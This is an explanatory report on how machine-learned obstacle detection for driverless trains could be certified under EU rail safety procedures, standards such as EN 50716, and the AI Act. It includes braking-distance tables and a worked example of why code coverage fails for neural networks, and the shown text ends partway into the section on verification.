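# Certifying machine-learned obstacle detection for driverless trains

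## What must a driverless train detect, and why use machine learning for it?

Obstacle detection means finding people or objects on or near the track ahead of a train and reporting them to the train's control system. On main lines today, the driver does the finding by looking out of the front window. A train with nobody in the cab needs equipment to do this instead. Most of the equipment now under development relies on a trained network, which is a neural network whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Rail authorities have decades of practice in approving hand-written software but very little in approving trained networks, which is one reason driverless trains are still kept off ordinary lines.

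The usual motive for driverless trains is a shortage of drivers. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an account of a German research project on driverless regional trains, cites forecasts of significantly fewer qualified drivers than reliable service needs. It also mentions the hope of reopening lines that are too expensive to run today. ProRail's *Automatic Shunting* (2023), on a self-driving freight locomotive in the Netherlands, also cites a shortage of drivers.

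### Grades of automation

The standard DIN EN 62290-1 divides train operation into five grades of automation, usually shortened to GoA.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | The driver drives on sight, with no automation. |
| 1 | The driver drives by the signals, and a protection system steps in if the driver overlooks one. |
| 2 | A technical system accelerates and brakes between stops. The driver starts the train, works the doors and watches the line. |
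| 3 | There is no driver. An attendant on board works the doors and can take over the driving. |
| 4 | The train needs no driver or attendant on board. A control centre can intervene. |

The hard step is from grade 2 to grade 3. A grade 3 attendant may be anywhere in the train, so from grade 3 upward equipment has to watch the line. An industry survey rated watching the line as the most challenging of the driver's tasks to automate, according to *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023), which presents an open set of sensor recordings from a rail vehicle in Hamburg.

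### What signalling leaves to the driver

Signalling already keeps trains apart. An interlocking, the trackside system that sets and locks routes, gives each train a movement authority, permission to run as far as a stated point. Automatic train protection on board compares the train's speed and position with that authority and brakes if the train is about to overrun it. Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, keep this arrangement in their design for a driverless train. The conventional core still makes every braking decision, and an added obstacle detection module reports to it when there is an obstacle at distance *d*.

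The signalling does not observe the track itself. A person, a stalled car or a fallen tree sends no position report, so a train's movement authority stays in force even when one of them is in its path. Some level crossings have their own detectors, but these can miss obstacles too. The widely used inductive loop, a buried wire that responds to metal, detects cars but not pedestrians, as Yan and Bengtsson (2026) point out in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*.

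Almost all the deaths on European railways fall in this gap. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, quotes Eurostat figures for 2021 in which moving trains striking people account for 64.5% of fatalities and level-crossing accidents for 34.3%. Collisions between rail vehicles, together with everything else, make up the remaining 1.2%. (Suicides are not in these figures.)

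Accident statistics also leave out most of what drivers do, because they cover only events that did harm. Rosić, Stamenković and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, surveyed 68 train drivers in Serbia with an average of almost 22 years in the job. The drivers reported 53 collisions with people, suicides included, and 255 near misses. At level crossings they reported 69 collisions and 217 near misses. Many of the near-miss figures are estimates from memory, so the ratios of near misses to collisions are rough. A machine that replaces the driver will have to handle the situations that led to near misses as well as those that led to accidents. Rosić and colleagues found the most detailed reporting in Denmark, whose safety authority also includes avoided collisions with some types of obstacle.

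A driverless train must detect many things. *Documentation of use cases for Perception system* (Thiyagarajan, Le Maguet et al., 2023), written for the EU research programme Europe's Rail, consolidates 59 candidate situations into 21. These include people, livestock and objects on the track, as well as lineside signals, fire on an embankment, flooding, a buckled rail and damage to the overhead line. The equipment should also ignore harmless items, which Yan and Bengtsson say include newspapers, cardboard boxes, falling snow and an umbrella that nobody is holding.

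Many driverless trains already run where obstacles rarely reach the track. Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, cite a count of 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities as of March 2018. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) explain in *RailGoerl24* that these metros need no on-board equipment to detect people because they run in tunnels or behind barriers. The best-known exception is the mining company Rio Tinto, which runs freight trains up to 2.4 km long at grade 4 in Australia, on a network that is not closed off but has hardly anyone living along it. By contrast, European main lines have level crossings and long unfenced stretches, yards have staff on foot among the wagons, and trams share the street with pedestrians and road traffic. Rosić and colleagues report that most EU infrastructure managers consider fencing whole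 lines, the obvious alternative to detection, too expensive, and that in practice fences do not keep every obstacle out.

### From sensor to brake

The first step in detection on a train is sensing, and each type of sensor has different weaknesses. A colour camera gives fine detail but needs light and clear air, and a single camera does not measure depth, so a shadow can be mistaken for an object. Two cameras a fixed distance apart recover depth from the difference between their images. A thermal camera records heat and works in the dark. Lidar times the return of laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, which pass through fog, rain and dust far better than light does, but its picture is coarse and it may merge two people standing close together into one target. Developers therefore combine sensors. The OSDaR23 vehicle, for example,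 carried six colour cameras, three infrared cameras, six lidars and a radar.

In the next step, recognition, a trained network takes in an image or a cloud of points and outputs a set of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "road vehicle" and a score. Software discards boxes whose score falls below a chosen threshold. It then estimates the distance to each remaining object, which determines whether the ordinary service brake is enough or the train needs the emergency brake.

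The system must then decide whether the object is an obstacle, meaning that it lies in the train's own path, a tube of space that follows the rails and is as wide and high as the train needs. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of grade 4 freight trains, identifies this assignment to a track, along with the different distances involved, as what distinguishes rail detection from detection for cars. On a distant curve, an error of a few metres in the estimated distance can make a person on the next track appear to be on the train's own track. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (2021) describes the same problem at close range, where poles and fences stood so near the rails that a slight angular error made them appear to be obstacles.

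The last step is deciding how to respond. A train cannot steer, so it can only sound the horn, slow down or stop. On the Siemens tram, an object in an outer warning zone triggered only the bell, while an object in the collision zone made the tram plan a stop short of it. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme used on a Dutch test train, in which the train slows for a person beside the track and stops for a person on it.

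A detection system can miss a real obstacle, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting an obstacle that is not there or not dangerous. Either error can arise at any stage of the process. For example, if the network recognises a person correctly but the software then assigns that person to the wrong track, the result is still a miss. Typical false alarms on the Dutch train were people standing behind the safety line on a platform and, in curves, trains on the adjacent track.

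Lowering the score threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Tagiew argues that the false-alarm rate must be much lower than the miss rate, because the track is empty nearly all the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector judges ten images a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in one of every 100,000 empty images. It processes 36,000 images an hour, so it raises a false alarm roughly every three hours. Missing one of every 100,000 real obstacles, however, would hardly ever lead to an injury. Real systems reduce false alarms by waiting until they detect an obstacle in several images, which slightly delays their response.

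### Why developers train the recognition step

Programmers have tried to write the recognition rules by hand, and Yan and Bengtsson describe one such method. The program first looks for the rails as lines in the image, using a standard technique called the Hough transform. A second routine marks edges, where brightness changes sharply, and discards small isolated shapes. The program then moves a small window up each rail from the bottom of the image. Where the shape inside the window differs too much from the expected shape of a bare rail, the program widens the window to include the abnormal object.

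This method depends on someone choosing what counts as "sharply", "small" and "too much", and no single choice works at noon, at dusk, on wet ballast and in the shadow of a bridge. It also can't tell whether an odd shape on the rail is a child or a bin bag. Other early methods compared successive images or measured apparent motion, and *RailVQA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often produced high rates of false alarms in noisy surroundings. To train a network, people label thousands of images, and training adjusts the network's numbers until its output matches the labels, so nobody has to define what a person looks like.

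Herrmann and colleagues compared a neural network with two threshold-based methods on a related problem, detecting from vibration whether a wheel has just run over something. They rolled a freight wagon over steel, wood, roof tiles and animal bones at up to 15 km/h. The neural network averaged 99.6% accuracy on the recordings, against 85.3% and 88.6% for the threshold methods. The experiment was small, with 60 objects and 96 ordinary events such as passing over switches, and it involved no cameras. The comparison is informative because the researchers also tuned the thresholds on the same examples, using an optimisation routine. The threshold methods presumably did worse because a few cut-off values cannot describe the pattern that distinguishes a bone from a switch.

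A network trained to recognise a list of labelled object types may not respond at all to a type outside it, a drawback that Yan and Bengtsson mention alongside the shadow problem. Zhang and colleagues find that existing railway methods generalise poorly to rare cases, and serious accidents tend to be rare cases. More data would help, but railways have little of it. For people on or near the track, the RailGoerl24 paper counts seven open datasets from 2019 to 2023, all relatively small. Its own dataset adds 12,205 images from a test centre, in which actors play trespassers, including one lying on the rails. The train always moved away from the actors for their safety, and nothing was recorded at night. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) surveys a wide range of promising network designs and finds that their practical use in railway operations is still limited.

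### Braking distance and the safe state

How far ahead a detector must work follows from the speed of the train. Under steady braking the stopping distance is

distance = v² / 2a

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* the deceleration. The table assumes a = 0.7 m/s², a cautious figure; Tagiew works with 1 m/s² for emergency braking. The last column adds two seconds, also an assumption, for the system to recognise the obstacle and for the brakes to take hold.

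| Speed | Braking distance | With two seconds' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 22 m | 33 m |
| 40 km/h | 88 m | 110 m |
| 80 km/h | 353 m | 397 m |
| 120 km/h | 794 m | 860 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a train at 120 km/h needs 36 times the distance of a train at 20 km/h. Human drivers cannot reliably see that far. In measurements collected by the OSDaR23 team, the median distance at which drivers noticed a person on the track was 240 m by day and under 60 m at night. A train travelling at 120 km/h that starts braking 240 m from a person is still doing about 100 km/h when it reaches them. Tagiew accordingly describes predicting collisions on railways as mostly a matter of limiting damage. Early braking lowers the speed of impact, and the horn, which a motorist can hear from perhaps 350 m, gives people some seconds to get out of a stranded car. How well drivers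 perform matters a good deal for the approval of driverless trains. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles.

At low speed, a train can stop within the distance at which sensors detect obstacles. The Siemens tram could reliably detect a pram from more than 80 m away, and needed about 80 m to stop from 50 km/h. That left no margin, so its developers limited it to 40 km/h on the approach to pedestrian crossings, which by the same formula cuts the braking distance to about 51 m. Pfaff, writing on rail freight, reports that crews in yards mostly move trains on sight, typically at no more than 25 km/h across Europe. From that speed a train stops in 34 m, or 48 m with the two-second delay. The Dutch cameras detected people at 50 to 70 m in good daylight,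 just far enough for a train to stop in time.

This is why depot runs came first. The train is slow, it can run without passengers, and the driver it replaces also drove on sight. Germany's Automated Train project also chose to show a train getting itself ready for service, as reported in heise online's *Projekt Automated Train demonstriert automatischen Zugverkehr* (2026). Haxthausen and colleagues left high-speed passenger trains out of their design because they found experimental evidence for obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h.

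Unlike an aircraft in flight, a train can stop when its equipment is in doubt. Standstill is therefore usually a train's safe state, the engineering term for a condition that a system can fall back on without danger. In the design by Haxthausen and colleagues, a failure of obstacle detection leads to an emergency stop, after which the train may continue in a restricted mode. Standstill is not safe everywhere, since a train can come to rest in a tunnel or beside a burning embankment. Tagiew also notes that on many main-line trains nobody can release the emergency brake before the train has come to a complete halt, and that such stops delay the traffic behind and damage the vehicles. An operator whose trains keep stopping for shadows will want a higher detection threshold, which makes the system miss more obstacles.

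## How does a rail safety system get approved?

In the EU, a company that wants to introduce a new safety function on the railway has to demonstrate that the function is acceptably safe. An independent body checks the demonstration, and a public authority then decides whether the train may run. The procedure is the same for a door lock as for a trained network, so it also applies to an operator that wants to run regional trains at grade 4, with a trained network detecting obstacles instead of a driver.

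For most equipment, the operator could look up the requirements in the technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs), which are binding EU rules for each part of the railway, such as vehicles or signalling. A product that conforms to them already meets much of what approval requires. But Rosić and colleagues found in 2022 that neither the TSIs nor national rules contained requirements for on-board obstacle detection. They note that some requirements can be inferred from the rules for drivers, though these differ between countries. For example, British drivers must report leaves on the track, which many other countries don't require. The operator therefore has to work out its own safety requirements and justify them.

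### From the idea to a list of hazards

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (European Commission, 2013) sets out the procedure for approving a rail safety system, called the common safety method (CSM). The "proposer", which may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager or a manufacturer, is responsible for carrying it out.

The proposer first judges whether the change is significant. It considers how bad the consequences of a failure could credibly be, and how novel and complex the change is. It also considers how hard the change would be to monitor in service or to reverse, and whether it adds to earlier changes that were each judged not significant. If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to keep a written justification. Rosić and colleagues consider replacing a driver with obstacle detection "undoubtedly" significant. A camera that merely warns a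 driver who still watches the line is less clearly significant, because the proposer may take into account safety barriers outside the new system, such as the driver.

For a significant change, the proposer then defines the system's purpose, boundary, interfaces with other equipment and operating environment, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. For the obstacle detector, these assumptions would include the train's braking performance and the signalling system's role in keeping trains apart.

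Next, a team with wide-ranging expertise looks for every reasonably foreseeable hazard. The detector might miss a person, assign a person to the wrong track or report too late to be of use. A false alarm might stop the train in a tunnel. Each hazard goes into a hazard record, with the measures against it and the name of whoever is responsible for them. The team need not analyse a hazard further if the risk is so small that no extra measure would be reasonable, but it has to give its reasons. After the project ends, the operator keeps the record up to date for as long as the system is in service.

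### Three ways to accept a risk

For the remaining hazards, the proposer must show that the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's regulation offers three principles for doing so, and the proposer can choose different ones for different hazards.

The easiest way to show that a risk is acceptable is to apply a code of practice, a written set of rules known to control the hazard. The code must be widely recognised in the railway field, or the proposer must justify it to the assessor. Once a suitable code covers a hazard, the risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis. For example, a European fire standard for rail vehicles covers fire in the detector's cables, but no comparable code exists for recognising a person on the track.

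The proposer can instead compare the new system with a similar one, called a reference system. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, and it must still qualify for approval today. Its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the new system. A driverless mining railway in empty country is unlikely to qualify as a reference for a suburban line. Where the new system deviates from the reference, the proposer has to show that it is at least as safe. Rosić and colleagues want a similar comparison for obstacle detection, with the safety that drivers achieve as the benchmark.

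The third principle is explicit risk estimation, in which the proposer estimates how often a hazard will lead to harm and how severe the harm will be. An amendment of 2015 added two design targets for failures of technical functions:

- If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, typically one that affects many people and kills several, it may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour.
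- If a failure could lead directly to a critical accident, one that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, it may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour.

If 1,000 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs five million hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would have one such failure every two years on average, and at 10⁻⁹, one every 200 years.

"Directly" means that no other failure has to happen first. If an independent barrier stands between the failure and the accident, the proposer may use a less demanding target, provided it can show that overall safety is the same. It may also use one if it can show that this maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned.

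The regulation also requires an estimate to be robust, so that small changes in the assumptions do not lead to very different requirements. This is hard to meet for obstacle detection because the estimate depends on how often people and vehicles are in a train's path, and much of the evidence on that, such as the near misses in the Serbian survey, comes from drivers' memories.

### Random and systematic failures

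Meeting a numerical target is not enough, because engineers can calculate a failure rate for only some kinds of failure.

A random failure happens when a part breaks or wears out at a moment nobody can predict. Manufacturers know roughly how often a given type of relay or memory chip fails, so engineers can add up the rates and calculate how often the whole unit will fail dangerously. They can also fit a second unit with its own power supply. The two units rarely break in the same minute, and the train can stop if their outputs disagree.

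A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, manufacture, installation, operation or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer leaves the gradient out of a braking calculation, every train with that software will brake too late on every steep descent. A second computer running the same program will make the same error at the same moment. Software does not wear out, and there are no component data for calculating its failure rate.

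Rail standards treat random and systematic failures differently. Engineers calculate the rate of random failures, and they limit systematic failures by following prescribed methods of specification, design, review and testing. A safety integrity level (SIL) sets both a range for the failure rate and how rigorous this work must be.

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
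|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| Basic integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more | 100,000 hours or fewer |

Strictly, these rates apply to functions, and the standards call them tolerable functional failure rates. A tolerable hazard rate applies to the hazard itself, and the two rates are equal when the failure of one function is enough to cause the hazard. When several functions contribute, engineers divide the hazard rate among them. The target for catastrophic accidents is at the strict end of SIL 4, and the target for critical accidents is at the strict end of SIL 2.

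Based on long experience with conventional equipment, the railway industry has agreed to treat the methods prescribed for SIL 4 as rigorous enough for that level. A team that follows all of them has not measured a systematic failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The European Commission's regulation gives this agreement legal force. A proposer that relies on one of the design targets must also control systematic failures, using processes that match the target and are defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". Such standards exist for conventional electronics and hand-written software.

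### The life cycle and the safety case

EN 50126, the European standard for the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railway systems, arranges the work in twelve phases.

| Phases | Content | Work on the obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Concept, system definition, risk analysis | The operator chooses lines and speeds, and the team records the hazards. |
| 4–5 | System requirements, division among the parts | Engineers set a detection range and a failure rate and share them out among sensors, computer and brakes. |
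| 6–8 | Design, manufacture, integration | The supplier builds the detector and connects it to the train's control system. |
| 9–10 | Validation, acceptance | Testers check the finished system against its requirements, and the operator accepts it. |
| 11–12 | Operation and maintenance, decommissioning | Staff clean the lenses, record failures and eventually remove the equipment. |

Each phase uses the results of earlier ones. An assessor can trace a phase 3 hazard to a requirement, then to a part of the design and finally to a test. If engineers discover a new hazard during testing, they return to the risk analysis.

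A companion standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, sets out the evidence an electronic signalling system needs for acceptance (*EN 50129*, 2026). Rosić and colleagues argue that obstacle detection by its nature belongs with the control and signalling equipment, although it is not signalling in the traditional sense. Software has a separate standard, EN 50716.

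The evidence goes into a safety case, which begins with an exact definition of the system, followed by reports on how the developer managed quality and safety. A technical safety report then explains why the design is safe, including what happens when parts fail and how the system withstands heat, vibration and interference. The safety case also refers to the safety cases of any equipment the system depends on, and ends with a conclusion.

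The technical report must also list application conditions, which are the rules that users must follow for the safety argument to hold. If the detector is safe only up to 40 km/h, or only with clean lenses, the operator becomes responsible for meeting that condition.

Suppliers can write a safety case for a generic product, for a generic type of application or for one specific installation. CENELEC intends the first two for cross-acceptance, in which one authority accepts a product without reassessing it because another authority has already accepted it. A supplier could prove once that its detector's computer is sound, but each railway would still have to show that the detector suits its own line.

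CENELEC's members approved the 2026 edition in March, but a standards catalogue still listed it as unpublished in May. The new edition replaces the 2018 one and keeps the same scope. The main technical changes concern the reuse of existing systems, software tools, cybersecurity, qualification tests, basic integrity and electrical insulation, but not machine learning.

### Who checks and who decides

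The independent safety assessor, called the assessment body in the European Commission's regulation, starts work early in the project and checks whether the proposer has applied the risk procedure properly and whether the results are sound. The assessor may be an outside firm or a separate unit within the proposer's organisation. Either way, it normally needs accreditation or official recognition. It must also meet an international standard for inspection bodies and be competent in every part of the railway that the change affects. For a trained detector, this presumably means employing people who understand neural networks, although the regulation predates such proposals and does not mention neural networks.

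The assessor delivers a safety assessment report but has no formal veto. The proposer, the company that wants the change, decides how to respond to the report's conclusions and must document its reasons where it disagrees. It then signs a declaration that all identified hazards and their risks are acceptably controlled. Legal responsibility therefore stays with the proposer.

A second checker, the notified body, verifies that the train conforms to the TSIs. Rosić and colleagues found no requirements for obstacle detection in the TSIs, so most of the scrutiny of a detector falls to the independent safety assessor.

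Finally, the manufacturer or operator applies for authorisation. For vehicles that will run in several member states, it applies to the European Union Agency for Railways. For vehicles that will run in only one, it can apply to either the agency or the national safety authority. The national authority also authorises trackside equipment.

Under the European Commission's regulation, a national authority must accept the proposer's declaration and can demand further checks or analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. Other assessors must also accept a completed assessment of the same system, but only for use under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. An assessor would therefore not have to accept a favourable report on a detector in a German depot when assessing it for a snowy line in Finland.

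### How the EU AI Act reaches rail

Since 2024 the EU has also had a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Obstacle detection on a main-line train fits this description. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a train's AI system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. They also list false negatives and false positives (for a detector, misses and false alarms) as possible malfunctions.

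An obstacle detector would still count as a safety component if its supplier described it as automation. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but it treats any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk status normally brings direct duties on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Almost none of these duties apply directly to rail suppliers. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws in two sections, and the rail interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797, is in Section B with the laws on cars, aircraft and ships. Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply to Section B products: the classification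 rule, a new article on testing in real-world conditions and the closing articles of the Act.

One of those closing articles, Article 106, amends the rail interoperability directive so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rail specifications on AI safety components. The duties are therefore meant to reach suppliers through revised TSIs. The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom over how closely to follow those requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in a recital that laws such as the rail directive will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but gives no date.

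As of December 2026, Article 106's instruction to the Commission is in force, having applied since 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules for products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. Classification alone brings rail suppliers few obligations until the rail rules change, so the 2028 date matters less to them than it seems to. In the meantime, member states may allow real-world tests of AI systems in Section B products if they first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission.

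The European Union gave late standards as one reason for the amendment. The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn broad duties, such as "accuracy", into technical requirements that a company can meet and an assessor can check. These standards fell behind schedule, as did the national arrangements for conformity assessment. The amending regulation also calls for standards that combine the AI requirements with those of individual sectors. These are supposed to build on the general AI standards, so any rail version is likely to be delayed too.

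This arrangement does not cover metros and trams, because the interoperability directive excludes them. The common safety method does not apply to them either where EU rail safety law excludes them. They fall under national law, such as Germany's construction and operating code for tramways, which also covers metros.

An AI system can also be high-risk under the AI Act if its use is listed in Annex III. The entry on critical infrastructure names road traffic but not rail, so it is unclear whether it covers trams that run in the street. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, reports three conditions for this entry. The system must be a safety component, it must serve the management and operation of the infrastructure, and its user must be an officially designated critical entity. The Commission also reads "safety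 component" narrowly, to mean something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Examples include a system that controls traffic lights and one that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges. A detector that protects pedestrians from trams does not obviously belong with these, though the examples in the summary do not mention trams or metros. If it falls outside the entry, the Act's high-risk rules will not cover it, even though trams meet pedestrians more often than other rail vehicles do.

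### The United States and Japan

The United States and Japan also judge a new system against the safety that railways already achieve, but they divide the work differently.

In the United States, the regulator itself examines the safety argument. Under Part 236, Subpart H of the federal railroad safety rules, a railroad introducing a new processor-based signalling or train control product prepares a product safety plan for the Federal Railroad Administration. The plan must establish "with a high degree of confidence" that the product will not raise the risk above its previous level. The rules do not routinely require an independent assessment, but the agency can demand one. State agencies oversee metros and most light rail instead.

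Japan's transport ministry uses performance rules. Its 2001 ordinance on technical standards for railways sets out what equipment must achieve, and each railway company writes its own detailed implementation standards and notifies the ministry. In 2022, a ministry study group on automated driving said that driverless trains on ordinary lines, including lines with level crossings, should be at least as safe as trains with drivers.

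## Why does a trained network not fit the rail software standard?

EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), is the acknowledged standard for controlling systematic failures in railway software. It replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling software, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

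CENELEC admits in the standard's introduction that nobody knows how to prove the absence of faults in reasonably complex safety software. The standard therefore requires evidence of how people specified, wrote and checked the program. The developers of a trained network may work just as carefully, but much of their work does not produce such evidence.

### From requirement to code

Work starts with a software requirements specification, which has to be complete, precise and verifiable. A designer turns it into an architecture made up of components, and an implementer writes the code for each one. For example, a requirement for the braking software might be to apply the emergency brake if a reported obstacle is closer than the stopping distance plus 20 m. The designer assigns this requirement to one component, and the implementer writes a line of code that compares the obstacle's distance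 with this limit. A tester checks the code with one obstacle just inside the limit and another just outside it.

The standard requires traceability, which means a documented link at every step. The links work in both directions, so an assessor can also start from a piece of code and find the requirement behind it. If developers cannot adequately trace some part of the software, they must demonstrate that it does not affect safety.

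Other people check each step. A verifier examines the output of each phase, and a validator judges whether the finished software meets its requirements and suits its intended use. Nobody may release the software for operation without the validator's authorisation. From SIL 1 upwards, an independent assessor also reviews the software.

Testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that no test has reached may do something nobody asked for, or it may point to a gap in the tests. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that ran, branch coverage is the share of outcomes taken at each decision, and path coverage is the share of complete routes followed through the program.

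The integrity level determines how much of this a developer has to do. These are some of the entries in the standard's tables:

| Technique | Basic integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Fully defined external interfaces | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Statement coverage | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
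| Branch coverage | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

For many tasks the standard also lists approved combinations of techniques. If a developer uses one of these, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied it correctly. A developer who chooses something else has to justify it, and the assessor may disagree.

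### What the standard says about machine learning

The last row of the table comes from Table A.3, on software architecture. A developer may still use machine learning at SIL 1 to 4, where it is "not recommended", after recording the rationale in the project's quality assurance plan. However, none of the approved combinations includes machine learning, and CENELEC gives no example of a rationale that would be good enough. At basic integrity, the level below SIL 1, the developer needs neither a rationale nor an assessor.

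Annex C, which is guidance and not binding, explains the reasons. It lists four problems that CENELEC calls hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with techniques that exist or are under development:

- The training data must contain enough cases to make it unlikely that a situation missing from the data will occur in service.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software. They therefore do not know what their tests have covered, and they cannot fall back on static analysis, which examines code without running it.
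- A network is useful because it generalises to cases that nobody defined beforehand, which makes it hard to check whether it has learned the correct function.
- A small change in a picture can completely change the result, because the network has learned statistical correlations and not causes.

The annex offers no method for handling these problems and notes that no generally recognised good practice has emerged. Thomas and Conrad (2025) likewise find in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on when or how to use and certify it.

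In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed the objectives of the aircraft software standard and found that trained networks conflict with its requirements for traceability, coverage and verification. All three conflicts also arise in rail.

### Traceability: what does each number do?

A trained network consists of short, general code and weights, the numbers set by training, of which there may be millions. Suppose a requirement is to report a person on the track 200 m ahead in daylight. No single weight or small group of weights does this. Each weight usually contributes a little to the network's response to people, signal posts and shadows, so an engineer can't say which requirement it serves. Under the rule for untraceable parts, the developer would have to show that the weights have no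 bearing on safety, which is false.

Thomas and Conrad point out that a detector's requirements for the computer and the algorithm, such as a limit on response time, can still be traced in the usual way. But most requirements describe what the detector should recognise, and developers express these through the images they choose for training and testing instead of breaking them down into detailed written requirements. A task defined this way can be ambiguous, biased or incomplete. For example, if nobody collects images of people crouching between the rails, the detailed definition of the task omits such people, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

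As a partial remedy, Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating conditions into very small domains, each with its own requirements, images and tests. An assessor could then trace a requirement to a set of data, though not to specific weights in the network. Thomas and Conrad hope that methods for explaining networks will eventually show which parts of a network contribute to each requirement.

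A supplier is unlikely to avoid the problem by treating the weights as configuration data. Railway software often combines one generic program with a separate file of gradients and speed limits for each line. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating weights this way in aircraft software and rejected it, because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. An engineer can check a table of gradients entry by entry against a survey of the line, but has no comparable reference for a table of weights.

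### Coverage: a worked example

Consider a toy detector that looks at only two pixels. The first shows the place where a person might be standing and the second shows the ground behind. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The detector has two hidden units, which are small sums calculated on the way to the final score, and its code has ten lines:

```
 1  for each hidden unit:
 2      total = 0
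 3      for each pixel:
 4          total = total + weight × pixel
 5      if total < 0:
 6          total = 0
 7      store total
 8  score = sum of (output weight × stored total)
 9  if score > 0.5:
10      report a person
```

Training has set the weights so that unit A calculates the first pixel minus the second, and unit B calculates the second minus the first. Unit A therefore responds to a bright figure on a dark background, and unit B to a dark figure on a bright one. Both output weights are 1.

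The tester shows the detector a person in a bright jacket on dark ballast, with pixel values of 0.9 and 0.1. Unit A gives 0.8. Unit B gives −0.8, which line 6 changes to 0. The score is 0.8, so the detector reports a person. This one image tests all ten lines and both outcomes of the decision in line 5. If the tester adds an image of empty track, with both pixels at 0.5, the score is 0. This tests the other outcome of the decision in line 9, so the two images together achieve full statement and branch coverage.

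Now suppose the training images had included no snow, and training had left unit B's output weight at 0. The code is the same, both test images give the same scores as before, and coverage is still 100%. But when a person in a dark coat stands on snow, with pixel values of 0.1 and 0.9, the original network scores 0.8 and the new one scores 0. The new network misses the person, and the coverage report shows no difference between the two networks.

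Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage in real networks. In hand-written software, special cases usually have their own branches, so a test suite with no snow images leaves the snow branch unrun. In a network, the weights handle the special cases, and every image passes through the same few lines of code.

Path coverage would have caught the fault in the toy detector, because one of the routes through the program requires unit B to be positive. But a network with 1,000 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ routes, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to test. The programmer could also replace lines 5 and 6 with a built-in instruction that returns the larger of two numbers. That would remove the branches inside the network, so one image would again cover almost everything.

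EN 50716 permits other coverage measures if the developer can justify them. Researchers have proposed measures designed for networks, such as the share of units that the tests activate. Thomas and Conrad find that none of the approaches to structural coverage is universally accepted.

### Verification: deterministic but not specified

The conflict over verification arises because a reviewer can read a component's design and judge whether it is accurate and consistent with its requirements, but learns almost nothing from a list of weights. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that tests on separate data can support some of the verification objectives, and Thomas and Conrad conclude that developers can at least partially meet those objectives.

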